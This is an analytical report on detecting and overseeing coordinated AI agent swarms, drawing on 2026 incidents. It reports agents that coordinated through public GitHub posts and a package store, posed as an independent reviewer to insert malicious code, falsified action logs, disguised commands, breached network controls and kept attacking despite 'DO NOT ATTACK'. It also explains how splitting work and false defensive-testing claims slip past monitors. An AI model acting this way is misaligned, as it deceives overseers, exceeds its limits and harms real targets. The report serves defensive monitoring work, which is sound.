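Once agents can write to the public internet, nobody can list every channel they could use to communicate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered this problem in July 2026. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs in which agents attempted simulated hacking challenges. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

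One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. The agents did this without escaping any containment. The developer Simon Willison (2026) found the lack of network restrictions the most surprising part of the incident. He was not at all surprised by the attacks on real targets, given how AISI had set up the test.

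The accounts would have been poor evidence of who was acting. In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. An investigator relying on GitHub's account records could mistake one agent for two people or, where later agents took over an account, several agents for one. AISI could compare those records with the agents' transcripts.

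AISI's security staff noticed the activity on July 28, three days after it began, because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring and did not involve the messages between agents. AISI then needed GitHub's help to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access and is building finer network controls for these tests.

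This cooperation was on a much smaller scale than that on the July message board. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent, and it cautions that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions. But the earlier agent's accounts and instructions were enough for the later agents to cooperate without a live conversation.

### Proposals and standards in late 2026

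Most proposals for agent identity build on the login systems that companies already use. South and colleagues compare their scheme to a calendar application that gets permission to read someone's calendar. Alan Chan and co-authors go further and propose identifiers for individual instances of AI systems, along with "agent infrastructure", shared systems outside the agents that would help tie actions to agents and their users. *Provable Authority* describes such identifiers as a way to link an instance to an accountable party. Payment companies need something similar. In Google's protocol for purchases by agents, the user signs a mandate tied to the particular transaction.

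Official standards are at an earlier stage. In February, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and took comments until April 2. The paper consists largely of questions, such as what information an agent's identity must contain, whether it should be permanent or change with each task, and how organisations should issue and revoke keys. For a swarm, an identity for each run seems better, because a permanent identity for "the repair agent" would cover every copy of it.

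According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST received over 600 formal responses, and its project to demonstrate the technology is still at the planning stage. NIST has since released a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites further feedback on a rolling basis.

In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published a white paper on managing agents' identities, as *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025) announces. The community group that wrote it cannot turn it into a standard, because such groups are for discussion and do not produce specifications, according to the Foundation's *Let's Discuss Identity Management in AI*.

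*OpenID Connect Agent Identity Claims for Autonomous AI Agents* (Sharif, 2026) proposes specific fields for a token, including the agent's owner and its authorised capabilities. Sharif, who works at a security company, is the sole author and submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not endorsed it. The draft was due to expire on September 27. A deployer can already issue individual, short-lived tokens inside its own systems, but there is no agreed format that an outside company would recognise.

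### What an identity cannot establish

Whoever is using a credential may not be the one it was issued to. The Hugging Face credentials that an agent posted on July 10 belonged to 14 real user accounts, so the agents initially looked like those users to the service. *Agent Authenticator* proposes tying credentials to particular hardware, so that a stolen copy would not work elsewhere. That would not help against an agent that controls the hardware.

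Theft is worse if it reaches the system that issues the tokens. OpenAI's agents obtained the package store's signing key, the secret that makes a token genuine. The agents that later regained administrator access from leftovers in the cache used this key to make a new token, which the store accepted. A valid token can therefore carry a false identity, so an investigator has to check that the issuer has a record of issuing it.

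Many identifiers also name software without naming anyone responsible for it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* counted 345 hidden instructions that GitHub projects used to try to protect themselves from outside agents, and about 32% of these included a request for the agent to identify itself. One template required the name of the tool and the model. If the agent answers truthfully, the project's maintainers learn which product they are dealing with, but not which of thousands of copies it is or whom to contact about damage.

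Identity schemes are hardest to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. South and colleagues want authenticated delegation to cover agents that people run themselves as well as those that a vendor provides. A cooperative owner could register a self-run agent, but an attacker has no reason to. Services could refuse every agent without a token, but an agent can pose as a person, as Mythos 5 did on GitHub. Identity schemes are therefore most useful for organisations that want their agents to be traceable. They would still cover many cases, since OpenAI and AISI both controlled the agents that caused their incidents and could have given each one a separate credential.

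### Access control or detection

If credentials are narrow enough, an overseer might not need to recognise swarms. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* argues that the system holding the data should refuse an unauthorised request before anyone has identified the threat. In its example, a contractor who is allowed to read thousands of one customer's engineering drawings requests a single drawing that belongs to another customer. The file service can refuse that request without knowing whether the contractor made a mistake, lost a password or is running an AI agent. It could do the same whether the request came from one agent or seven hundred. Identifying the threat first may also take too long. The essay cites a Microsoft case in which an agent went from searching for exposed credentials to extracting secrets in five minutes.

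The Hugging Face intrusion offers some support for this, because the damage depended heavily on what each credential allowed. One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol obtained temporary credentials for a single Hugging Face machine and could read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Another agent found a credential for the company's access-management tool and used it to list about 54 destinations.

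The limits have to sit outside the model, however, as when a database refuses a command, so that they don't depend on the agent's restraint or honesty. In AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the GitHub attack in a simulation and edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the target was a real person and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples. They also relay a finding from Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident of its own. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in that incident, because the model's faulty reasoning would have justified its actions.

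OpenAI, by contrast, concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and that each safeguard needs independent ones beside it. On July 9, its outbound network controls stopped an agent from reaching the internet, but the agent then got around them through a previously unknown flaw in the package store. The store supplied software, separated the agents from the internet and had become their message board, so breaking into it defeated several protections at once.

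A group also gets many more attempts. If each agent had a 0.5% chance of finding a way through a barrier, the chance that at least one of 700 independent agents succeeds would be 1 − 0.995^700, or about 97%. Copies of one model tend to try similar things, so the real figure would be lower. But if the agents share a channel, they can all use a method once one of them finds it. On July 11, agents in separate runs reproduced another agent's method of extracting data from Hugging Face. Closing channels limits how far such a method spreads, even when it cannot stop an agent from finding one.

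Strict access control should come first, because it works immediately, even against groups of agents that nobody has noticed. It makes detection less urgent in cases like the engineering drawings, where the request itself breaks a rule. It doesn't help when every request is permitted and the harm comes from their combination, or when agents have found a flaw that the defender doesn't know about. The attempts it blocks can also help with detection. On July 6, the rebuilt package store rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, about 35 hours before an agent got through.

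## Recognising one operation spread over many requests

Many steps in a cyberattack are also steps in ordinary work. An administrator lists the services on a network, a security tester checks whether a password still works, and an analyst sorts a database by sensitivity. Suppose three agents each send one of these tasks to an AI provider. A monitor that judges each request by itself has no good basis for blocking any of them. But if all three tasks concern the same company, follow one another within an hour, and the later ones use a password that the first agent found, together they look like a break-in. A monitor can only detect this pattern if it keeps some record of earlier requests.

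A stricter per-request monitor would mostly block more administrators and testers. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the usual security frameworks have the same weakness, because most assume that a system handles each request independently of earlier ones.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used its programming tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002, and confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

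Human attackers chose the targets, and software they had built around Claude divided each attack into small technical tasks and assigned them to separate Claude agents. The software also tracked progress, collected the results and moved the attack from one phase to the next. Each agent received its task without the plan behind it, and Anthropic writes that each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The attackers also told Claude that they worked for genuine cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

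Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, but a model that receives one small task has no more context than a per-request monitor. The claim that the work was defensive testing made refusal even less likely, because it gave an innocent explanation for any task that looked suspicious. An agent has little chance of checking this from inside the conversation.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence it describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to use it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. People also authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. The percentage therefore measures how much labour the attackers automated, but it is a poor measure of who made the important decisions, since a person could have ended an intrusion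 by withholding a single approval. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic says the operation came to light because of "the sustained nature of the attack". At its peak, the attackers' software sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. A monitor that checks each request separately cannot measure that rate. Anthropic does not explain exactly which pattern raised the alarm. After the alarm, it spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them, which suggests that the alarm exposed only part of the operation and investigators had to link the rest.

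Outsiders can check little of this. The report names no victims and includes no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that other companies could look for in their own logs. It gives no evidence for the attribution to a state. Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, and did not publish the calculation. It could see only what the attackers did through Claude. If they also did a lot of work by hand or with other models, the AI's share of the operation would be different. The account of how the attackers divided the work is better supported, because Anthropic had the requests.

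### How weak signals add up

A small calculation shows why linking requests can help so much. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of innocent requests and 2% of requests that belong to an attack. A provider sorts its traffic into a million groups of requests that seem to belong together, and 100 of these groups, or one in 10,000, are operations.

If each group contains 1,000 requests, the provider handles a billion requests. Per-request monitoring raises about ten million flags, and only 2,000 of them come from operations. Someone who investigated a random flag would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding an attack.

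The provider can instead count the flags in each group and raise an alarm when the count reaches a threshold.

| | 1,000 linked requests per group | 10,000 linked requests per group |
|---|---|---|
| Average flags in an innocent group | 10 | 100 |
| Average flags in an operation | 20 | 200 |
| Standard deviation in an innocent group | 3.1 | 9.9 |
| Flags needed for an alarm | 20 | 150 |
| Operations caught, out of 100 | About 53 | Nearly all |
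| False alarms | About 3,300 | About 2 |

With 1,000 requests per group, only about one alarm in 63 is real. Lowering the threshold to 15 flags would catch more of the operations, about 90 of the 100, but produce about 82,000 false alarms.

With 10,000 requests per group, almost every alarm is real, even though the monitor is no more accurate on a single request than before. Ten times as many requests make the gap between the average flag counts for innocent groups and operations ten times larger, from 10 flags to 100, while the random variation grows only by the square root of ten, or about three times. An alarm threshold of 150 flags is then about five standard deviations above the average for innocent groups and more than three below the average for operations.

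The same calculation shows what a provider loses by failing to link accounts. If an operation makes 10,000 requests through ten accounts and the provider treats each account separately, it has ten groups of 1,000 requests, so the first column applies.

### When the flags are not independent

These figures are based on two assumptions that don't hold in real traffic: that every innocent group has the same 1% flag rate, and that a flag on one request doesn't make a flag on the next request in the group more likely.

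Agents often retry a failed request with small changes, and a monitor that flags the first version will probably flag the others. In the extreme case, requests come in batches of ten that the monitor always treats alike. An innocent group then needs only 15 flagged batches to reach 150 flags, so false alarms rise from 2 to about 82,000. The provider can avoid this by counting each batch once, but it then has only 1,000 independent pieces of evidence from 10,000 requests.

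Some innocent customers also set off the flag more often than others. Suppose one innocent group in 1,000 belongs to a security company whose legitimate work sets off the flag 2% of the time. There would be about 1,000 such groups, and nearly all of them would cause an alarm. Linking more requests would not help, because these groups have the same flag rate as real operations. The provider would need different information, such as confirmation from the security company's client that it had agreed to the test. GTG-1002 tried to pass as this kind of customer by claiming to do defensive testing.

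Linking can also fail by including unrelated requests. If half of the 10,000 requests in a group come from innocent colleagues on the same account, the operation's expected count falls from 200 to 150, and the alarm catches only about half of such operations.

A provider should measure how often its alarm goes off on real innocent traffic before relying on it. When there are 10,000 innocent groups for every operation, small errors in the assumptions can cause many false alarms, each of which takes up a reviewer's time.

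### What can connect two requests

The calculation started from known groups of requests. In practice, the provider has to work out which requests belong together, and each clue it could use has an innocent explanation.

| Link | What it can connect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Requests under one login | Several people share the login, or a thief uses it |
| Payment | Accounts with the same payer | A reseller pays for many unrelated customers |
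| Infrastructure | Requests from the same machines or network addresses | An office or cloud service puts many users behind one address |
| Target | Agents working on the same company or system | The company's own staff and testers work on it too |
| Timing | Bursts, pauses and handovers that coincide | Many businesses run jobs on the same schedule |
| Shared artefacts | The same unusual file, password or note in several tasks | Popular tools and public files turn up everywhere |

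Shared artefacts are often the most useful evidence for finding a swarm, because agents that cooperate have to pass results to one another. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude kept structured notes of the services it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of the attack, so that operators could resume the work or hand it over. The same notes appearing under two accounts would be hard to explain as a coincidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations in July 2026 by matching lists of stolen credentials.

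Refusals can be evidence too. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, the security company's own account of the twelve-agent campaign, reports that commercial models helped the operator build infrastructure but resisted every prompt aimed at finding or exploiting weaknesses, and repeatedly requested proof that the work was legal. A monitor that checks each request separately would count each refusal as a success and take no further action. A monitor that links requests could keep the refusals on the account's record and use them to interpret the infrastructure work, which looked harmless by itself. A curious student can also trigger refusals, so they should raise suspicion but not be treated as proof of wrongdoing.

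### Privacy, deletion and missing providers

To link requests, a provider has to record what its customers do over days or weeks. In the example above, 9,999 of every 10,000 groups are innocent. Prompts can contain medical details, trade secrets or private messages. European data protection law requires organisations to limit the personal data they collect and to keep it no longer than necessary for their purpose.

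A provider can link requests without storing all of their text. The alarm in the example needs only a group number, a time and a record of whether the flag fired. The provider could delete the prompts quickly and keep these records for longer, but a reviewer would then have no prompts to check when an alarm fired. One compromise is to start keeping a group's text when its count becomes unusual, well before the count reaches the alarm threshold. The reviewer would then have recent prompts, but not those from the beginning of the operation.

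Deletion periods limit how much evidence a provider can accumulate. An operation that sends 200 requests a day takes 50 days to reach 10,000 requests. If the provider deletes all records, including flags, after five days, it never has more than 1,000 requests to count, however long the operation lasts.

The evidence may also be spread over several companies. Suppose an operation sends 1,000 requests to each of ten providers, all of which set their alarm at 20 flags. About five will raise an alarm. But each provider also has thousands of false alarms, and none can tell that this one is real.

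The ten providers could recover most of the lost evidence by comparing alarms, without sharing prompts. If they act only when at least three of them have an alarm about the same customer, they catch about 96% of operations. If innocent customers also use all ten providers, there are about 4 false alarms per million customers. These figures again assume that the providers' alarms are independent, which is doubtful when providers use similar monitors and serve the same security testers. The providers would also need to reliably recognise the same customer, which is difficult if the operator uses stolen or invented identities. Lawmakers should decide whether companies must share such information.

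None of this works when the attacker runs the models locally, as the operator of the twelve-agent campaign did for the offensive work. In that case, only the targets and the networks between them and the attacker have traffic to link.

### The campaign against Taiwan's government

A campaign from July 2026 shows how much an overseer can miss without the attackers' own files. Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity company, found an archive that a group of AI agents had produced while attacking a government in Asia. Most of the details come only from Dream, which sells defences to governments.

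In TechRadar's *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense*, a Dream executive describes a campaign against Taiwanese government systems in which AI agents carried out twelve waves of attacks in about four days. Up to eight agents worked in parallel, and they took over more than 85 government employees' accounts. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты самостоятельно провели 12 волн атак на госсистемы Тайваня, взломав 85 аккаунтов*, which draws on Dream's full report, adds that the agents were labelled in the files with letters from A to Q. Each agent in a wave had its own task, and the results of one wave shaped the plan for the next. By Dream's count, the agents mapped 21 connected government systems and collected at least 2,564 records about people.

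Dream did not name the country, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed on August 13 that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July. The ministry's statement supports the outline of Dream's account but does not confirm the number of agents, accounts or records. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, according to CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*.

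The accounts also differ on how independently the agents worked. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) makes the strongest claim in its title. According to The Insider, Dream calls the attack almost autonomous, while the ministry describes a mixture of manual work and help from agents. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Reuters that "There's still a human in there somewhere", because somebody had to choose the target and set the goal. The ministry's description is the safest to accept, because Dream's archive shows what the agents recorded, but people may have done other work that left no trace in it.

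The agents worked on many systems at once, so staff who guarded one of the 21 systems could see only the activity that reached it. However, the agents used 84 of the 85 stolen accounts to move into internal systems through a shared sign-on service, which could have linked the logins. It is ordinary for one employee to open an unfamiliar system, but when dozens do so within a few days, the logins deserve a check even if every password is correct.

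It is unclear how quickly anyone made such a connection. The ministry reports that its monitoring units detected the attack in July and that a national security institute began issuing warnings on July 20. Dream dates the four-day campaign to early July. If both describe the same events, the warnings came roughly two weeks later, but the ministry may have noticed the activity well before then.

Nobody has established what an AI provider could have detected. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* reports that Dream could not determine which model powered the agents. The model might have run on the attackers' own machines. The operators got around its safeguards by presenting the intrusion as an authorised security test, much as GTG-1002 had the year before.

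### Detecting a swarm from the service it visits

A service under attack has no access to the agents' prompts or messages, and it may be unable to identify which of its visitors are agents. *SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) tests whether the service can still recognise a coordinated group from the requests it receives. The paper covers reconnaissance, in which many visitors each collect a little information about a service and combine it elsewhere.

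Researchers built an imitation of a city government's online service in an isolated network, where between 10 and 10,000 simulated visitors made three requests each. Three requests are too few to trigger a limit on individual visitors, so a detector had to find a pattern across the whole population. Four of the eleven scenarios were innocent, including one with unusually broad browsing and one with bulk access to records. The other seven were attacks, of which the researchers used two to train their detectors and kept five for testing. In one of those five, attackers made up only a fifth of the visitors. Running each scenario ten times at each of four population sizes produced 440 runs and about 3.7 million requests.

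Some detectors scored short stretches of traffic separately. Others used a method called CUSUM, which keeps a running total of suspicion. For each new stretch, the detector adds the suspicion score and, in one version, subtracts a fixed allowance of 0.5. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero. Suppose four successive stretches each score 1.1 and the alarm is set at 2. No single score is high enough to set off the alarm, but the total rises to 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and then 2.4, which sets it off at the fourth stretch. Innocent traffic that scores below 0.5 on average tends to bring the total back towards zero.

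| Detector | Attacks caught, types used in training | Attacks caught, new types | False alarms in innocent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison with known traffic | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Fixed formula for systematic browsing | 93.75% | 7.5% | 0.625% |
| CUSUM | 75% | 20.5% | 1.25% |
| CUSUM with combined signals | 48.75% | 21.5% | 0.625% |

The statistical comparison caught every familiar attack without a false alarm but missed 97% of the new ones. Testing it only on familiar attacks would have made it look like an excellent defence. CUSUM did better on new attacks, which supports accumulating weak evidence over time, but it still missed about four in five of them.

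Larger groups were not always easier to detect. Plain CUSUM caught 52.9% of attacks with 100 visitors, 34.3% with 1,000 and 57.1% with 10,000. The version with combined signals failed at the two smallest sizes but caught 85.7% of attacks with 10,000 visitors. It raised no false alarms in the 40 innocent runs at that size, but this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. A detector with a true rate of 7% would have about a 5% chance of raising none in 40 runs.

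Even the measured false-alarm rates would be too high for a service where attacks are rare. If a million cases include 100 attacks, a detector that raises a false alarm in 1.25% of innocent cases would produce about 12,500 false alarms. Plain CUSUM caught 36.1% of attacks in the experiment, so it would find about 36 of the 100.

Some attempts to detect coordination directly made the results worse. The researchers measured how visitors divided the service's resources among themselves, expecting a coordinated group to leave fewer gaps and duplicate less work. Removing this evidence from one combined detector raised its detection rate from 8.2% to 28.9%. They conclude that their measures need more work, since the innocent scenarios also contained broad and orderly browsing.

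Detectors also have to raise the alarm early. For each attack, Tavakkoli and colleagues measured the share of the service's distinct items that visitors had covered by the time of the alarm, or by the end of the run if there was no alarm. The average was 4.89% for plain CUSUM and 6.15% for both the fixed formula and the statistical comparison. Whether this difference matters depends on which items the attackers obtained, and the experiment used harmless synthetic data.

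The experiment has other limits. Its visitors followed scripts and were not AI agents, and all of them used one artificial service. The laboratory also gave the detectors the start and end of each run. A real service receives a continuous stream of traffic in which several groups may overlap, so it would first have to work out which requests belong together.

Some difficulties would remain even with a perfect detector. Suppose a stream of traffic is equally likely to be innocent or an attack. Tavakkoli and colleagues point out that nobody can classify it correctly more often than

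accuracy = ½ × (1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two kinds of traffic differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In the earlier example, TV for a single request is 0.01, the difference between a 2% and a 1% flag rate, so the best possible accuracy is 50.5%. With 1,000 independent requests, TV rises to about 0.81 and the best possible accuracy to about 91%. But if an attack's pattern of traffic is identical to that of innocent use, TV stays at 0 and linking more requests does not improve accuracy.

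A service in that position has to change what visitors can obtain or what it knows about them. Tavakkoli and colleagues suggest limiting permissions to the visitor's task, asking for more proof in selected cases, and removing unnecessary details from responses. For example, their imitation service had a diagnostic page that revealed technical information visitors did not need. Removing it would keep that information from every visitor, including groups that no detector had recognised.

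## Watching a group of agents at work and stopping it

A company that runs its own agents can see much more than a service that only receives their requests. The company can read the agents' transcripts, log their network traffic, search their shared storage and stop any agent. OpenAI could do all of this in July 2026, but its staff did not connect the alerts until after the attack on Hugging Face was over. A company running agents therefore also has to know which records to read together, how many alerts its reviewers can handle and what to shut down first.

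### What a deployer can watch

| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The commands an agent ran and their results | The purpose of a command, or a command the agent disguised |
| Chain of thought | Plans and reasons | Anything the model does not write down |
| Network traffic | Connections between machines, including those made by programs that agents left behind | Messages inside a permitted service |
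| Shared storage | Notes, files and credentials that pass between agents | Work that an agent keeps on its own machine |

General security tools raised OpenAI's alerts of June 27 and July 19. These tools detect odd activity on a machine or account, but responders then have to trace it to a run and work out what the agents were trying to do. Reading the chain of thought is often the fastest way to learn this. In July the agents wrote quite openly about cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that many were inclined to falsify the record of their actions but had little inclination to alter their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read the reasoning too.

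An agent has to issue commands to break into a server, even if it leaves the plan out of its chain of thought, but the record of those commands can be wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified the record in some places, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true if OpenAI keeps a separate log that the agents could not reach. Other deployers can do the same by recording tool calls outside the machine where the agent works.

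### Signs that belong to the group

Some warning signs appear only when an overseer compares agents. One is that agents with unrelated tasks read the same artefact. Thousands of agents may download a popular software package published outside the company, but it is much more unusual for agents to read a file that an agent in another run wrote. For each such file, a monitor can count how many different tasks the agents that opened it were working on.

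OpenAI could have started this check early. The first known case of an agent writing an arbitrary file to the package store was on April 20, about three weeks before an agent left the first request for help there. A single write proves little, but when an agent from another run opens the file, the deployer has reason to read both transcripts.

Another sign is an agent assigning work to another agent without the authority to do so. In the accounting example, the coordinator may tell agent B to repair a function because the delegation chain gives it that authority. If agent A starts giving agent B jobs, the monitor should raise an alert, even if each job is harmless. Such exchanges were fairly easy to recognise among the July agents because they addressed one another by name and used fixed words such as HOLD and VETO.

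The third sign is that the same discovery appears in many transcripts. For example, hundreds of agents adopted the method of extracting Hugging Face's data after one agent posted a reproduction of the method. Copies of one model can also arrive at the same idea independently, so a monitor should check whether each agent had read the post before it used the method.

A company under attack may also notice the duplication. Hugging Face's responders observed that the attackers repeated actions that had already succeeded, according to the security company Elastic. Parallel agents do this when they don't know what the others have finished, though a single agent that has lost track of its own work may do it too.

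### Monitoring the agent, the team and the mission

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to organise such comparisons. In its simulation, a language model planned the actions of each vehicle in a reconnaissance swarm of three drones and a ground vehicle. The swarm's orders forbade it to assemble a complete profile of a site called Facility X without approval. An attacker planted a note telling the swarm to divide the job, and each vehicle collected one part (coordinates, images, details of communications or access routes) without breaking its own rules.

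The researchers placed monitors at three levels. The same levels would work for the accounting repair.

| Level | Question in the simulation | Question in the accounting repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Is this vehicle within its own limits? | Does agent B delete only test invoices? |
| Team | Which parts of the profile has this squad collected? | Are agents on the same module overwriting each other's repairs? |
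| Whole mission | Has the swarm assembled the forbidden profile? | Have all thirty agents together exceeded the engineer's limit on deletions? |

In one version, the vehicles belonged to two squads. One squad had collected three parts of the profile and the other had the fourth, so neither had broken the rule, and only the mission monitor could detect that the profile was complete. In another test, the swarm had to send 1,200 bytes, with a limit of 500 bytes per vehicle and 900 for the whole swarm. When two vehicles shared the work, each sent 600 bytes and broke its own limit, but when three shared it, each sent 400 and only the swarm's total was over the limit.

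The mission monitor depends on reports from below, some of which may go missing. Kekatos and colleagues therefore include in every verdict both whether the monitor found a violation and how complete its evidence was. If the monitor has received reports of all four parts of the profile, it reports a violation even when other reports are missing, because further reports of collecting could not undo the finding. A missing report of an approval could undo it, so a deployer should log approvals especially carefully. If the monitor has found no violation but evidence is missing, it must return "unknown". Numbering the reports makes gaps detectable, and a separate clock shows when a vehicle has gone silent.

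The attack involved three violations: departing from the profile, sending excess transmissions and entering a restricted zone. The researchers ran each violation once without faults, once with a lost report and once with a jammed vehicle, for a total of nine cases.

| Monitoring | Violations detected | Reported as unknown | Wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitor on each vehicle | 0 | 0 | 9 |
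| Central monitor that ignores missing reports | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Central monitor that tracks missing reports | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Tracking the gaps caught no additional violations, but it turned three false all-clears into open questions to investigate. It also creates work, because with a two-second limit the clock wrongly reported a silent vehicle about 2.9 times per mission. A ten-second limit removed these errors, but real jamming then took about nine seconds to detect.

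The zero in the last column holds for a simulation in which the researchers knew the forbidden combination and wrote it into the monitor. The monitor would miss a group with a goal they had not foreseen. In the main tests, the researchers also assume that vehicles may fall silent but cannot falsify their reports. A cyber deployer cannot rely on that assumption, because some of OpenAI's agents disguised commands and others gained administrator control of the store through which they communicated.

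An unplanned swarm is harder to monitor because nobody knows which agents belong to it. A monitor for each planned team would have had no reason to compare OpenAI's agents, which came from separate runs. The upper levels of monitoring should therefore group agents by the resources they share. If two agents can read and write to the same package store, one monitor should cover both, whatever their tasks are.

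### The reviewers' load

Suppose a deployer runs 30,000 agents, each making 200 tool calls a day. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% then produces

30,000 × 200 × 0.001 = 6,000 false alerts a day.

At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 1,000 hours, or the full working day of 125 people.

The deployer could let the monitor stop agents without waiting for a reviewer, but then false alarms would interrupt the work. If the errors are independent, an agent has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in 200 calls. For a team of thirty agents that depend on each other's output, the chance that a false alarm stops at least one of them during the day is above 99%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and warns that it may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. In ChatGPT or the coding tool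 Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In other products, such as the API, the task stops.

Reviewers can also save time by reading only the most serious alerts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an idea of how much. OpenAI took 54,218 past internal coding tasks, had Astra continue each one in a simulation, and used a monitor to grade the results from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers conduct to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as disabling a monitoring system. The monitor gave grade 3 to 34 tasks (0.063%), grade 4 to none, and grade 1 or 2 to 13.62%. At these rates, 30,000 tasks a day would produce about 19 serious flags and 4,100 minor ones. At ten minutes per flag, the serious ones would take roughly three hours to review and the minor ones 680. The flags include real misbehaviour as well as false alarms, so these rates don't measure the monitor's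 error rate.

Ignoring minor flags is risky when agents work as a group. An agent that leaves a note asking for a missing file has done nothing very serious, but OpenAI's first message board grew from notes like that. The deployer should at least keep the minor flags and count them by the folder, account or service involved.

Grouping alerts by shared resource can also cut the workload. Suppose 5,400 of the 6,000 daily alerts involve 60 shared resources, with 90 alerts each, and the other 600 are unrelated. If a reviewer needs half an hour per group, the groups take 30 hours and the single alerts take 100. The total falls from 1,000 hours to 130, a day's work for about 16 people. Reviewers also see patterns that they couldn't see in the separate alerts, such as agents with 40 different tasks all writing to one folder.

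However, a group can hide a real attack among false alarms. For example, a broken package might cause 81 agents to retry a download and set off the monitor while nine others misuse the same store. A reviewer who opens five of the 90 alerts at random has about a 58% chance of missing all nine. The reviewer would probably do better by opening the earliest alert, alerts from agents that wrote something, and alerts from tasks that had the least reason to use the store.

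Hugging Face's experience supports grouping. According to Elastic, the company first detected the July intrusion through AI-assisted triage that connected signals scattered across its security records. Elastic sells a tool for the same job and demonstrated it by replaying the intrusion, but it used mock data and published no error rates. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) argues more broadly that people can't realistically monitor the most capable models without using more AI. The deployer then also has to check the AI reviewers, for instance by planting known cases among the alerts and counting how many the reviewers find.

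### OpenAI's plan

Before the incident, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring focused on employees' use of coding agents. OpenAI has since extended it to training and test runs of its frontier models and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. Its August report also sets out what should happen after an alert.

| Step | Rule | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Security and research staff hear of concerning activity within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces it | A goal |
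| Paging | The most severe alerts reach staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment | In place |
| Pause | Staff pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Expected of staff |
| Automatic stop | Evaluations end if nobody answers the page | In development |
| Targeted halt | Staff stop all evaluations of one workload, agent or evaluation type | In development |

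The pause rule is probably the most important change. On-call staff now need a reason to let a suspicious run continue, whereas in June they could let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate. It includes unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, so the agents' behaviour as a group can be grounds for action.

The time limits are still long for a swarm. On July 11, an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on the board 26 minutes after the first disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data. A notification that took the full 30 minutes would have arrived after every agent on the board could use the credentials. The 30 minutes also start when a monitor surfaces the activity, which may be well after it begins. A deployer can shorten the delay by letting monitors automatically pause access to a shared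 service while staff investigate, which interrupts fewer agents than stopping every run.

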